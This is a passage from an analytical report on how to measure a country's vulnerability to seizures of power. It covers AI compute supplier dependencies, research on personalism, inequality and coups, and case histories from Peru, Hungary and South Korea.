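Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future computing and infrastructure leases alone at $417 billion. Such contracts bind both sides, because a supplier that has built data centers for one customer also loses if that customer leaves.

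*SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its AI data centers, Colossus and Colossus II. That is $15 billion a year, or about 80 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Musk thus controls both a rival model and some of the computers Anthropic depends on, though the payments give SpaceX a strong financial reason to keep providing them. A Google executive, Donald Harrison, sits on SpaceX's board, according to International Business Times' *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*.

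Microsoft and OpenAI likewise depend on each other. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that agreements with OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, almost 11 percent of its revenue. Although its stake in OpenAI has been shrinking, Microsoft has rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032. Selling the whole stake would not necessarily end those rights, so an analyst who tracked only ownership could miss Microsoft's access to the models.

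Whether a supplier can stop a developer depends on how much spare computing capacity the developer has. Suppose a developer gets 40 percent of its computing from one cloud company, 35 percent from another and 25 percent from its own data centers, and needs 70 percent of the total to keep its government systems running. Losing either cloud company would leave it with 60 or 65 percent, so either company could shut the systems down alone. If the developer needed only 50 percent, neither could. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of supplier concentration would be the same in both cases.

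Chip makers can exert influence less quickly than cloud companies. They can refuse to deliver next year's chips, but chips already installed usually keep working, whereas a cloud company can disconnect a customer the same day. During a short seizure of power, the people who run data centers therefore matter more than those who design chips.

### Who owns the computers, and where they are

A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the share of total performance in its data owned by companies rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Governments and universities owned much of the rest. Supercomputers in the United States accounted for about 75 percent of the total performance, and those in China for about 15 percent.

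These percentages are estimates for the systems in the dataset, which covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Secret systems are the most likely to be missing, and they matter most for judging what a government could do without outside help. The American share would also be too high if, for example, Chinese companies disclosed a smaller proportion of their data centers than American companies did.

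Epoch AI's newer data cover individual sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, with a power capacity of about 946 megawatts. Researchers estimate capacity from satellite images, permits and company announcements. These estimates indicate how many chips a site could run, but not who uses them. An ownership table would attribute all of Colossus 2 to SpaceX, although Anthropic rents part of the Colossus capacity.

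A vulnerability rating needs to identify at least the owner of each large data center, its main user, and the government that could send police to the building. If an American company runs a data center in the Gulf for a European customer, the company, the customer, and the host government could each have some power to interrupt the work.

### What makes an AI firm domestic

Measuring AI concentration in a country requires deciding which firms belong to it. Google DeepMind is partly British by location because its headquarters are in London, but it is American by ownership because Alphabet's shareholders ultimately control it. Mistral is based in France, and one of its large shareholders is a Dutch company.

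Counting shareholders' nationalities can also mislead. SpaceX offered up to 55.6 million shares to small investors in seven European countries. If those investors bought every share, they would own part of a frontier developer but have less than 0.1 percent of the votes, too few to influence what it does.

Most countries have no frontier developer, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which sums the squares of firms' market shares, is undefined for them. Recording it as zero would rank these countries as the least concentrated in the world. Including smaller AI companies would produce a number, but it might have little to do with the systems the government relies on.

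Suppose a country has ten small AI firms with equal sales, and one family controls six of them. The government runs 90 percent of its AI work on one foreign model and 1 percent on a model from each local firm.

| Indicator | What it groups together | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Each firm based in the country | 1,000 |
| Ownership | Firms based in the country with the same controller | 4,000 |
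| Use | The government's AI work with the same supplier | 8,110 |

All three calculations are correct. The location figure measures competition in the local industry, and the ownership figure shows the family's influence over it. The usage figure is most relevant to a seizure of power, because it shows that one supplier could interrupt most of the government's AI work.

The measure should cover specific tasks rather than total spending. A government may spend more on a model that drafts speeches than on one that matches faces for the police, but the face-matching model could be more useful to a plotter. Governments also keep many security contracts secret, so the most important ones will often be the hardest to find.

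Foreign control of AI firms can protect a country from its own leader. A president can threaten a local owner with tax inspectors or prison, but has less power over an executive in another country. The foreign company may also refuse to help the president in a crisis, or its own government may forbid it to. But the company may not understand what is happening in time, and a country that depends on it is vulnerable to pressure from abroad.

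DeepSeek and Mistral have published model weights that anyone can download. A ministry that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers does not need the developer's cooperation, so the developer's share classes hardly matter. The people who could still refuse to cooperate are the ministry's technicians and its computer suppliers.

### When a government can overrule the owners

Company documents show who controls a firm as long as the state does not intervene. A government with enough legal power can take some decisions away from founders and directors. The small group in control of the firm then includes any officials who can use that power without the approval of a court or parliament.

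In a 2026 dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic challenged the sanctions in court.

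Anthropic's share classes stop investors from overruling the founders but do not constrain a government, so they did not protect the company from the sanctions. The sanctions could punish Anthropic's refusal and exclude it from government work, but they did not give Hegseth command of the models for the uses it had ruled out. A law allowing him to compel the company would have made its executives' agreement unnecessary, although engineers might still have refused to do the work.

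The dispute also resembles the example of the minister who asks one firm after another. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified systems. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits, so it does not prove that a rival accepted what Anthropic had refused. But a refusal constrains a government less if it can quickly replace the supplier.

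Legal power can also add people who can block a company's decisions. Delaware's attorney general used her authority to secure the OpenAI Foundation's right to halt OpenAI's releases. She does not answer to the president or to OpenAI's shareholders, so plotters who needed OpenAI's models might also have to overcome her opposition, if she learned of the plot in time.

For each important supplier, an analyst can ask which official may demand access, change the permitted uses or replace the management, and whose consent that official needs. In China, a 2017 law requires organizations to support state intelligence work. Liang's large stake in DeepSeek may therefore let him overrule other investors but give him much less power against the state. If a single minister could give such an order in secret, a count of DeepSeek's shareholders would miss the minister making the decision and include Liang,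 who may be unable to refuse.

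## What concentration has predicted in cross-country statistics

Researchers have decades of data on personalism and inequality, and have compared them with coups, the collapse of dictatorships and the decline of democracies. Nobody can yet test whether control of AI firms helps to predict seizures of power, because there are no cases to test it on.

The results depend heavily on whether a study compares different countries or follows the same country over time. Comparing Sweden with South Africa mixes the effect of inequality with the effects of everything else that differs between them. Following one country over time removes the influence of geography, colonial history and other features that stay the same. Statisticians do this with "fixed effects", which in practice compare each country only with itself. Fixed effects cannot remove the influence of something that changes at the same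 time as inequality, such as an economic crisis. For personalist dictatorships, the two kinds of comparison give opposite answers.

### Why personalist dictatorships look both fragile and durable

Under Geddes's fixed types, personalist regimes collapse more often than party regimes. But when Joseph Wright used the yearly scores, which cover 1946 to 2010, he found that higher personalism was associated with less collapse.

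An invented example shows how both can be true. The figures are yearly chances of collapse.

| | Leader has less personal power | Leader has more personal power |
|---|---|---|
| Regime with an established party | 2% | 1% |
| Regime without one | 8% | 5% |

Suppose that in both party and personalist regimes, a leader who gains personal power makes the regime less likely to collapse, but that leaders usually have little of it in party regimes and a lot in personalist ones. The typical party regime then has a 2 percent chance of collapse and the typical personalist regime 5 percent, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that personal power raises the risk.

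Party regimes may outlast personalist ones because a party can choose a new leader when the old one dies, while a regime built around one man often ends with him. Within a single regime, a leader who takes over the police and military promotions becomes harder to remove while he is alive. Some of the reversal may also arise because a leader who stays in office for 20 years has more time to gain control than one who falls after two. His high score would then be partly a result of his long tenure rather than a cause of it.

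Regime collapse also differs from a seizure of power. A popular uprising can end a regime without a small group having planned it. If a politburo replaces its chairman by force but goes on ruling, power changes hands illegitimately without the regime collapsing.

### From coups to assassinations

John Chin, Abel Escribà-Folch, Wonjun Song and Joseph Wright looked at how elites try to remove dictators, in a 2022 study that PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics* summarizes. It covers all autocracies from 1946 to 2010 and finds that the method changes as personalism rises:

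- When personalism is low, elites use insider coups, which replace the leader but keep the existing group in power.
- At middle levels, they turn to regime-change coups, which remove the group as well.
- When personalism is highest, they rely increasingly on assassination.

The order makes sense given whose cooperation each method needs. Colleagues who still control the army and the party can agree among themselves to replace the leader. Once he has filled both with his own people, removing him means removing them too, which takes a larger and riskier plot. If that also becomes too dangerous, a single armed bodyguard can still try to kill him without telling anyone.

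But killing a leader does not give the assassin power. In a highly personalist regime, one person may be enough to remove the leader, while replacing him still takes many people. A rating of vulnerability to seizures of power should therefore not count a high risk of assassination as a high risk of a coup.

The finding concerns the mix of methods, so it does not imply that dictators face more attempts overall as they gain power. PoliSciData's figure of 45,000 data points also overstates the evidence. There are only 4,591 yearly scores, so the data points are probably months, and twelve months with the same leader and score provide little more information than one. The number of coups and assassinations in the data matters more.

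### How failed coups raise the score

Personalism affects the risk of a coup, and surviving a coup attempt tends to make a dictator's rule more personalist. Between 1946 and 2010, dictators' personalism scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.009 in years without a coup attempt and 0.06 in years when they survived one. A model of 139 failed coups compares each leader only with himself in the surrounding years. It shows the score falling slightly before the attempt, then rising from about 0.37 to 0.50 within two years. Military spending, oil income, income per person and economic growth don't account for the rise. The effect is weaker and less certain over the rest of a leader's time in office.

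A failed coup gives a dictator a motive and an excuse to take more power, and it shows him whom to remove. It also gives the colleagues who stayed out of the plot more reason to accept measures that protect him, because they have seen that a rival faction might have replaced them too.

This can happen quickly. In March 1971 President Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone survived a coup attempt led by his army commander. Within days, troops from Guinea arrived to protect him, and within two weeks he had proposed a new paramilitary force. He also purged officers from the commander's ethnic group and amended the constitution to make himself an executive president. His score rose from 0.25 to 0.59. Across all the cases, the increase is concentrated in leaders' control of the security forces, with no clearly detectable increase in their control of the party and civilian offices. Failed assassinations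 and the outbreak of civil wars have no comparable effect, which suggests that the increase is a response to challenges from inside the regime rather than to violence in general.

This makes the score hard to use as a predictor. Suppose a coup fails in June 1975 and the leader's score jumps by January 1976. A researcher who matched the coup with the 1976 score would conclude that personalist leaders provoke coups, when the coup came first. Using the January 1975 score avoids that mistake, but the years after the coup can still mislead. If no one tries again for ten years, those years count as evidence that personalism prevents coups, even though part of the reason may be that the likely plotters are dead, or that the army was loyal all along, which is why the coup failed.

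An analyst can reduce the problem by recording the date of the last coup attempt alongside each score, and by comparing leaders who reached the same score after an attempt with those who reached it without one. Vladimir Putin's score rose only from 0.54 to 0.61 during the 2000s, without a failed coup. Iraq's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 in a single year after a failed coup in 1973 against President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr and his deputy, Saddam Hussein. An analyst can learn more about a leader's own strategy from slow growth in a score than from a jump after a coup, which also reflects what his opponents did.

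### Ruling-party personalism and the decline of democracy

Frantz and colleagues compared their index of ruling-party personalism with three outcomes in democracies between 1991 and 2020: the level of democracy, on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1; a steep decline, defined as a fall of at least 10 percent from the level the leader inherited; and breakdown, when the country stops being a democracy. The simplest comparison uses only whether the leader founded the party.

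| | Leader founded the party | Party chose the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Average level of democracy | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Years with a steep decline | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Years in which democracy broke down | 3.1% | 0.9% |

These differences are large, but party founders also tend to win power in newer and weaker democracies. Frantz and colleagues therefore used country fixed effects, which compare a personalist leader with other leaders of the same country, and controlled for worldwide trends and the age of the democracy. Further versions also control for the level of democracy and the strength of the party system that each leader inherited. These models use the full index instead of party founding, and the effects are for an increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average leader and one who scores higher than five in six leaders.

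Such an increase raises the yearly chance of a steep decline by about 1.5 percentage points. It raises the yearly chance of breakdown by 1.2 to 1.4 points, which roughly doubles the average of 1.4 percent. The report's graph, which doesn't assume a straight-line relationship, shows a smaller effect on steep declines, with the yearly chance rising from just over 1 percent for leaders one standard deviation below the average to 2.2 percent for leaders one standard deviation above it.

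The model also estimates how much lower the level of democracy is under a more personalist leader. The report's table puts this effect at −0.021, although the text says −0.029. The text also mistakenly treats the effect as a loss that recurs every year and would exceed 10 percent after four years. Another version of the model, which includes the level of democracy in the two previous years, implies a fall of about 0.02 after four years and 0.026 in the long run. For most countries that would be a small change, so the increased risk of a sudden or steep decline is the more important result.

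These results depend on few cases, since only 27 leaders presided over a steep decline and there were 34 breakdowns. When each leader is counted once, 12.5 percent of those who had founded their party presided over a breakdown of democracy, compared with 3.9 percent of the others. Party founding is a useful warning sign, but seven out of eight founders left office, or were still in office when the data ended, without a breakdown.

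Some of the breakdowns are also military coups rather than takeovers by the leader. In Thailand in 2006, for example, the army removed Thaksin Shinawatra. Because he had founded his own party, a breakdown of this kind would strengthen the apparent link between personalism and the end of democracy, even though officers ended it. Steep declines are a better guide to what leaders themselves do.

### Why a leader's own party might not resist

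Frantz and colleagues propose three mechanisms. Senior figures in a new party have little experience working together, so they find it hard to organize against the leader. Personalist leaders fill high offices with relatives and loyalists, who would probably lose their positions without them. A politician who never had to negotiate their way up through an established party may also be less committed to democracy from the start.

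The difference between these explanations matters for judging how few people can act alone. Weak colleagues and dependent appointees reduce the number of people able to refuse, while a leader's lack of commitment affects only whether he tries. The regressions can't separate the two explanations, because a steep decline needs both a leader who wants it and a party that lets it happen.

CNAS's *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), which introduces a later book based on the same kind of data, describes personalist parties as lacking the incentive and the capacity to push back against the leader. It adds that attacks on state institutions deepen polarization and weaken supporters' commitment to democratic norms. This goes beyond the 2021 article, in which Frantz and colleagues found that polarization rises after the leader of a personalist party wins power but found no effect on citizens'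 support for democracy. Both can be true if a leader changes his own supporters' views while the average for all citizens stays about the same. Testing this would require examining supporters separately.

The direction of cause is uncertain here too. In data on about 400 leaders from 2000 to 2020, an increase in digital repression, such as censoring social media or shutting down the internet, is followed by higher personalism a year later, but higher personalism is not followed by more digital repression. The rise in personalism has to come from the index's two expert ratings. One of these goes up when a government portrays its leader as extraordinary, which it can do more easily if it censors critics. So for a leader already in office, a rising score may partly reflect a takeover that has begun.

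Experts also rate democracy, so some of the same biases may affect both ratings. An expert who distrusts a president might rate the party as more personalist and the elections as less free. The gap between party founders and other leaders is less exposed to this bias, because whether someone founded a party is a matter of record.

### Populism and polarization as rival explanations

Populist leaders often run personalist parties, so populism might explain the decline of democracy just as well as personalism does. Frantz and colleagues measured populism by how far a party attacks elites and glorifies ordinary people. Across 531 elections that brought leaders to power, more personalist leaders had more populist parties. When the model of breakdown included both, the estimated effect of personalism remained, at 1.4 points a year, while that of populism was 0.2 points and indistinguishable from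 zero. This favors personalism, but it does not show that populism is harmless, because the measure covers only the party's rhetoric in the year the leader was first elected to the top office. A leader may later become more hostile to courts and journalists without the measure changing.

Polarization is harder to treat as a rival explanation because it may be one of the ways personalism does damage. Voters who fear the other side may forgive their own leader for breaking the rules. In the report, polarization tends to grow under leaders who founded their party and shrink under those whose party chose them. The estimate for the full index is less certain. In models that control for the level of polarization the leader inherited, it is statistically significant when countries are compared with one another but narrowly misses significance when each country is compared only with itself. It is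 also significant in a model that controls for the previous year's polarization instead.

If personalism causes polarization, controlling for polarization hides part of personalism's effect. Suppose a personalist leader raises the yearly risk of a steep decline by 1.5 points, and 0.5 of that comes from voters becoming more polarized. Holding polarization constant would reduce the estimated effect to 1.0. Frantz and colleagues added 15 possible explanations to their model one at a time, including polarization, income per person, oil revenue and civil conflict, and the effect of personalism remained. That makes it unlikely that any one of them accounts for the result, though several together might.

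### Income inequality and democratic erosion

Inequality could matter before any particular leader appears. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) covers 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. It counts a democracy as eroding if expert ratings show a decline both in checks by courts and parliament and in checks by voters, journalists and civil society, and if an elected incumbent's power grab caused the decline. By this definition, democracy eroded in 22 countries, twice in one of them, and each episode lasted nine years on average.

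Their basic model predicts whether a country's democracy is eroding in a given year from its Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits. Each additional point on the 0-to-100 scale multiplies the odds of erosion by about 1.07.

| Country | Chance of being in a period of erosion |
|---|---|
| Sweden (Gini 26.4) | 4% |
| United States (Gini 38.4) | 8.4% |
| South Africa (the most unequal democracy in the data) | 31% |

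These probabilities count every year of erosion, not just the year it begins, so a country that erodes for nine years contributes nine positive cases. Only 23 periods of erosion began in about 1,900 country-years, or roughly one in every 80. Using 8.4 percent as the yearly risk of a new takeover in the United States would therefore overstate that risk considerably.

The link between inequality and democratic erosion holds when Rau and Stokes control for income per person, the calendar year, polarization, the age of the democracy and the quality of the bureaucracy. It also holds with Gini figures from four sources and a slightly different list of eroding countries. Income per person has a weaker and less consistent effect. Older democracies are no safer from erosion than young ones, although they are safer from coups. Rau and Stokes suggest that erosion may have risen over the years because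 leaders copy one another, but any other worldwide trend would look the same in the model.

Most of these models compare countries with one another. Inequality remains a significant predictor in a further test with country fixed effects, so erosion also tends to occur when a country is more unequal than it usually is. Countries where democracy never eroded don't contribute to this estimate, so it depends on the 22 where it did. Rau and Stokes consider it unlikely that erosion causes the inequality. Incomes became more equal under two leaders they count as eroding democracy, Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador.

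Using inequality, income per person and the year, the model ranks an eroding country-year above a non-eroding one 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Using only polarization and the year, it does so 83 percent of the time, and adding inequality raises this to 88 percent. Inequality therefore adds some predictive power beyond polarization, but less than the first figure might suggest. Stokes's more recent book, presented in UChicago News' *New book highlights economic inequality at the heart of democratic backsliding*, relies on the same study for this point, so it isn't independent confirmation.

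### Why this is not a finding about billionaires

The Gini coefficient for income, like the one for wealth, is a poor measure of concentration at the very top. Suppose one person in a country with a Gini of 34, the median in the study, gains 1 percent of the country's income at everyone else's expense. That person would have an extraordinary fortune, but the Gini would rise only to 34.7, and the predicted chance of erosion from 6.6 to 6.8 percent.

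Rau and Stokes also tested the shares of income and wealth that go to the richest 1 percent, the richest 10 percent and the poorer half. Larger shares at the top were associated with more erosion, and the top 1 percent's share of wealth was the best predictor by a small margin. But even the top 1 percent is far too large a group to plan a seizure of power. The wealth figures come from the World Inequality Database. If they include shares imputed from countries with similar income inequality, the wealth result partly repeats the income result.

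In the proposed mechanism, people who feel left behind lose confidence in courts, parliaments and elections, and become readier to elect a leader who attacks these institutions. This mechanism does not involve rich conspirators either. On this account, inequality makes it easier to win voters' consent for a takeover. That is not evidence that large fortunes let anyone seize power without the consent of soldiers or officials. Testing that would require data on whether the owners of the largest fortunes supported or opposed the leader.

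Personalism and inequality may also be parts of the same process, since inequality might make voters resentful and more likely to choose a politician who has founded a new party. Neither study's main models include the other's predictor. Frantz and colleagues' fixed effects remove lasting differences in inequality between countries but not changes over time. Until one model includes both predictors, adding the two estimated risks could count the same danger twice.

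### Inequality and coups

Rau and Stokes left out democracies that fell to coups, so their results don't measure the risk of a coup. In *Why class inequality breeds coups but not civil wars*, Houle (2016) argues that inequality between social classes fuels conflict over who gets what, but also leads to less structural coup-proofing, meaning measures such as splitting the armed forces into rival units. The resulting undivided army is strong enough to defeat insurgents before a rebellion becomes a civil war, but it is also better able to overthrow the government.

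Creating a paramilitary force loyal to the leader is one of the eight indicators of a dictator's personal power and also a typical form of coup-proofing. If Houle is right, rulers of very unequal countries do less coup-proofing, so inequality would raise the risk of a coup while personalism would lower it.

Which groups are unequal also matters. Houle and Bodea (2017), in *Ethnic inequality and coups in sub-Saharan Africa*, point out that many plotters depend on soldiers from their own ethnic group. They therefore look at large gaps in income and wealth between ethnic groups whose own members are about equally well off. Such groups are cohesive, which makes joint action easier, and a national Gini coefficient would not reveal this pattern of inequality. *Policy Change and Coups* (2015) finds that the risk of a coup rises considerably when a government makes a major policy change in a society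 with a skewed distribution, and attributes this to elites who stand to lose from the change.

Haggard and Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change*, note that attempts to link inequality with types of regime have produced mixed results. More equal countries do tend to be more democratic, but that is a comparison between countries. Theory does not resolve the question, because greater inequality gives the rich more to fear from democracy and so more reason to repress demands for it. For coups, then, inequality is better treated as a background condition than as a measure of how few people could carry one out.

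### Opposite effects on coups and takeovers

As a leader gains personal control, the risk of a coup against him and the risk of a takeover by him tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose that a president wins control of his party and then of military promotions, with these effects on the yearly risks:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by officers | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Takeover by the president | 1.2% | 2.6% |
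| Either | 3.2% | 3.2% |

A rating of total risk would show no change, and a regression that counted both events as "seizures of power" would show no effect of personalism. An analyst who uses an estimate from another study therefore needs to check which outcome it refers to.

The numbers in this example are invented, because no study described here estimates both effects in the same countries. The evidence that personal control protects a leader comes from dictatorships and uses a score that covers the security forces, while the evidence that it endangers democracy comes from elected governments and uses a score that covers the party. An elected leader who controls only the party may get no protection from it, since officers can still remove him, as Thai officers removed Thaksin. Taking over the party first could raise both the risk of a coup and the danger to democracy for a time, if it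 alarms the generals before he has a hold over them.

None of these samples contains a seizure carried out with advanced AI. The data on dictators' personalism end in 2010, and those in both studies of democratic decline end in 2020, so the estimates describe leaders who needed people to make arrests, count votes and guard buildings. Low ruling-party personalism predicted safety partly because colleagues who refused a leader could usually count on officials and soldiers to take their refusal seriously. If AI systems did much of the work of those officials and soldiers on the leader's orders, his colleagues' votes against him might no longer stop him.

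## Case histories of cooperation given and refused

Statistics on coups and takeovers record whether a leader succeeded, but seldom who agreed to help and who refused. Four well-documented cases supply some of that detail: Peru in the 1990s, Hungary under Viktor Orbán, South Korea in December 2024, and the boardroom dispute at OpenAI in November 2023. For each case, we can ask who wanted to act, whose help they needed, what was already concentrated, who refused, and what a concentration score taken beforehand would have shown.

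### Peru's self-coup of 1992

On April 5, 1992, President Alberto Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganizing the courts. Soldiers surrounded both and detained several politicians. Fujimori had few resources of his own. He was a political novice who had won the presidency in 1990 with a new party that held fewer than a fifth of the seats in the lower house.

Fujimori therefore needed the army. His link to it was Vladimiro Montesinos, a former officer who ran the intelligence service. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) cites a Peruvian analyst's view that Montesinos joined two weak partners, an army that had lost its prestige and a president with no organization behind him. The commanders publicly endorsed the self-coup, and polls showed that most Peruvians approved. Many legislators refused to accept it and swore in the vice president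 in Fujimori's place, but the army ignored the new appointee. In November a group of officers planned to arrest Fujimori, but loyal forces arrested them first.

The ruling-party index would have given a warning about Peru in early 1992, because Fujimori had founded his party and had no earlier career in politics. But the index measures how little a leader's own party can restrain him, and Fujimori had a motive to close Congress because other parties controlled it. A media score would have shown nothing unusual, because private television had several owners. A better sign was a late-1991 decree that let the president choose the heads of the armed services and keep them past retirement age. An analyst asking the security questions from the index for dictators would have noticed the decree.

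Peru's President Pedro Castillo also faced a hostile Congress, and in December 2022 he announced that he was dissolving it. The army and police said they would not support him, and Congress removed him the same day.

### What Montesinos paid for a third term

By 1998 Peru had a Congress and elections again, and Fujimori wanted a third term. Montesinos bribed the people whose cooperation was needed. He kept receipts, had recipients sign contracts, and secretly filmed many of the payments so that he could prove their guilt if they turned on him. McMillan and Zoido used these records to compare how much he paid different recipients.

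| | Usual monthly bribe | Total per month | How many Montesinos needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, partly a guess | A majority of a court, such as three of five Supreme Court judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 | 10 of 69 opposition members of Congress |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | More than $3 million | All the widely watched channels |

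McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos paid a typical channel owner about 100 times what he paid a politician. That ratio fits Channel 4, which received $1.5 million a month, better than Channel 2, which received $500,000. For Channel 5, their text gives a bribe close to Channel 2's, but their table lists a $9 million contract, which would be $1.5 million a month if it covered six months, as Channel 4's did. Their monthly total for television, more than $3 million, fits the higher figure. With either figure, television cost roughly ten times as much as Congress or the courts.

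Much of the difference comes from how many people Montesinos could do without. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, so he needed ten more votes for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their own parties as informants. With two votes to spare, no single member could extract more money by threatening to leave. But a single television channel with a large audience could expose the whole scheme if he didn't control it, whatever the other channels did.

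Suppose silence was worth $10 million a month to him. A politician who asked for $1 million would lose the deal to a colleague willing to take $10,000. The owner of the last independent channel could ask for almost all of the $10 million, because without that channel the money spent on the others would be wasted.

McMillan and Zoido also argue that more was at stake with television, because broadcasts create the common knowledge that citizens need to protest together. They consider the owners' wealth an incomplete explanation, since the channels were heavily in debt and their owners needed the money.

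These figures don't show which checks mattered most, because a price depends on the seller's bargaining position as well as on the value of what is sold. McMillan and Zoido argue that the checks reinforce one another. Suppose that controlling television alone was worth 40 to Montesinos, controlling the judges alone was worth nothing, and controlling both was worth 100. Once he controlled television, controlling the judges would add 60, more than television was worth on its own, even though he actually paid the judges about a twelfth of what he paid for television.

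Another reason judges were cheap was that the government had already weakened their independence. By 1997, 73 percent held provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them. The lists contain no prices for army commanders, whose support had decided the outcome in 1992.

A list of prices also omits people who refuse to sell. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million. After his channel reported on Montesinos's income, the government stripped him of his citizenship, and a compliant judge gave control of the channel to minority shareholders. The newspaper El Comercio and its cable channel, Channel N, stayed independent. Montesinos dismissed the paper because it printed only 80,000 copies, and Channel N had only tens of thousands of viewers.

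In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos bribing another congressman, and Channel N broadcast it repeatedly. The larger channels then showed it too, despite Montesinos's threats, and the government collapsed. We can infer what Montesinos feared from the size of the bribes he paid, but he underestimated Channel N, which helped bring him down.

A score based on ownership in 1999 would have recorded five private broadcasters with different owners. It would have missed contracts such as Channel 2's, which let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. He held the only copy of that contract. A score of Fujimori's personal power would also have missed that the regime depended on two people instead of one. Fujimori could not easily dismiss Montesinos, because Montesinos had tapes that could destroy the president.

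### Hungary's party and media under Orbán

Orbán could change the constitution legally with two thirds of parliament, so he did not need soldiers. Fidesz and its small ally won 263 of 386 seats in 2010, just over that threshold. Fidesz's rules already gave Orbán control over the choice of parliamentary candidates and, according to CNAS, over who led the parliamentary group.

A new electoral law then cut parliament to 199 seats, which put two thirds at 133. Fidesz and its ally won exactly 133 seats in 2014 and again in 2018, so any one of their members could have blocked a constitutional amendment. In 2016, after by-elections had cost the government two seats, an amendment on the resettlement of migrants received 131 votes and failed. All of Orbán's members voted for it, but the opposition refused to supply the two missing votes. Montesinos had bought spare votes to guard against a single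 refusal, whereas Orbán could manage without them because a member who rebelled was unlikely to be a candidate again.

In 2009, a rating of Orbán's control over Fidesz would have been a clearer warning than the ruling-party index, because the index would have weighed his founding of the party against his long career in it.

The media came under friendly ownership more slowly, and one owner broke with Orbán. Lajos Simicska, a friend of Orbán's since school, controlled a daily newspaper, a news channel and a radio station. When the two men quarreled in 2015, Simicska's outlets began criticizing the government. After Fidesz won again in April 2018, he closed the newspaper and sold his media holdings.

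That November, a group of pro-government owners gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, known by its Hungarian initials as KESMA. The government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority. Suppose that ten of these owners had each held 4 percent of the market. The merger would have raised their combined contribution to the HHI from 160 to 1,600. If all ten had already followed the government's line, that jump would reflect only a change in legal ownership. But the merger also made it harder for another owner to do what Simicska had done.

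Journalists also refused to cooperate. In 2020 more than 70 resigned from Index, Hungary's leading news site, after its management dismissed the editor. Many joined a new site, Telex, which readers helped to fund, though a television network would have been much harder to replace.

Orbán's main challenger in 2026, Péter Magyar, had belonged to the Fidesz elite. He became widely known through an interview on a YouTube channel in February 2024. His party, Tisza, had never contested a national parliamentary election before 2026 (PISM, *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*, 2026). In the election of April 12, 2026, it won 138 of the 199 seats and Fidesz won 55 (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, *Hungary election*, 2026). With nearly all votes counted, Tisza had 53.6 percent of the vote and Fidesz 37.8 percent (RFE/RL, 2026). Turnout was a record 79.5 percent on preliminary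 figures.

Control of a party guarantees a leader votes in parliament but not in elections. The election also showed the limits of Orbán's media power. If friendly outlets had 30 percent of the public's attention and the worst case in Prat's model applied, about 84 percent of those who voted for Fidesz or Tisza would have chosen Tisza without the outlets' influence. That is hard to believe, so either the outlets' audience was smaller or many people did not trust them. Magyar won more than two thirds of the seats with little more than half of the vote, under a Fidesz-designed electoral system that favors the largest party. That majority gave him the power to amend the constitution without other parties' support, which Orbán had used to remove limits on himself.

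Orbán had won the previous four elections, so his defeat does not show that his control had been weak. Some people had doubted that he would accept defeat, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that he congratulated Magyar surprisingly early on election night. The election therefore did not test whether officials and police would have helped him stay in office after losing. Losing an election also does not remove Fidesz's long-term appointees, such as Constitutional Court judges, who serve for 12 years.

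### South Korea's six hours of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law shortly before 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, and the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it. Yoon therefore needed soldiers and police to stop the Assembly from voting.

Yoon already had allies in the military command. The defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and the head of military counterintelligence had attended the same high school as him. Yoon had less control over his party, which he had joined only in 2021, after a career as a prosecutor.

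The cabinet was supposed to deliberate first. Yoon called 11 of its members to his office, but several testified that he only informed them of his decision (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). He went ahead without the signatures the law required. The ministers' right to be consulted did not stop him because the troops acted without waiting for proof that he had respected it.

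The police cooperated at first. I-CONnect reports that about 1,900 officers closed off the Assembly and more than 200 soldiers entered around midnight. But a colonel in the Capital Defense Command refused the helicopters carrying troops entry to Seoul's airspace three times because they had no clear mission, which delayed them by more than 40 minutes (The Diplomat, 2025). Meanwhile, legislators climbed the walls and citizens gathered outside.

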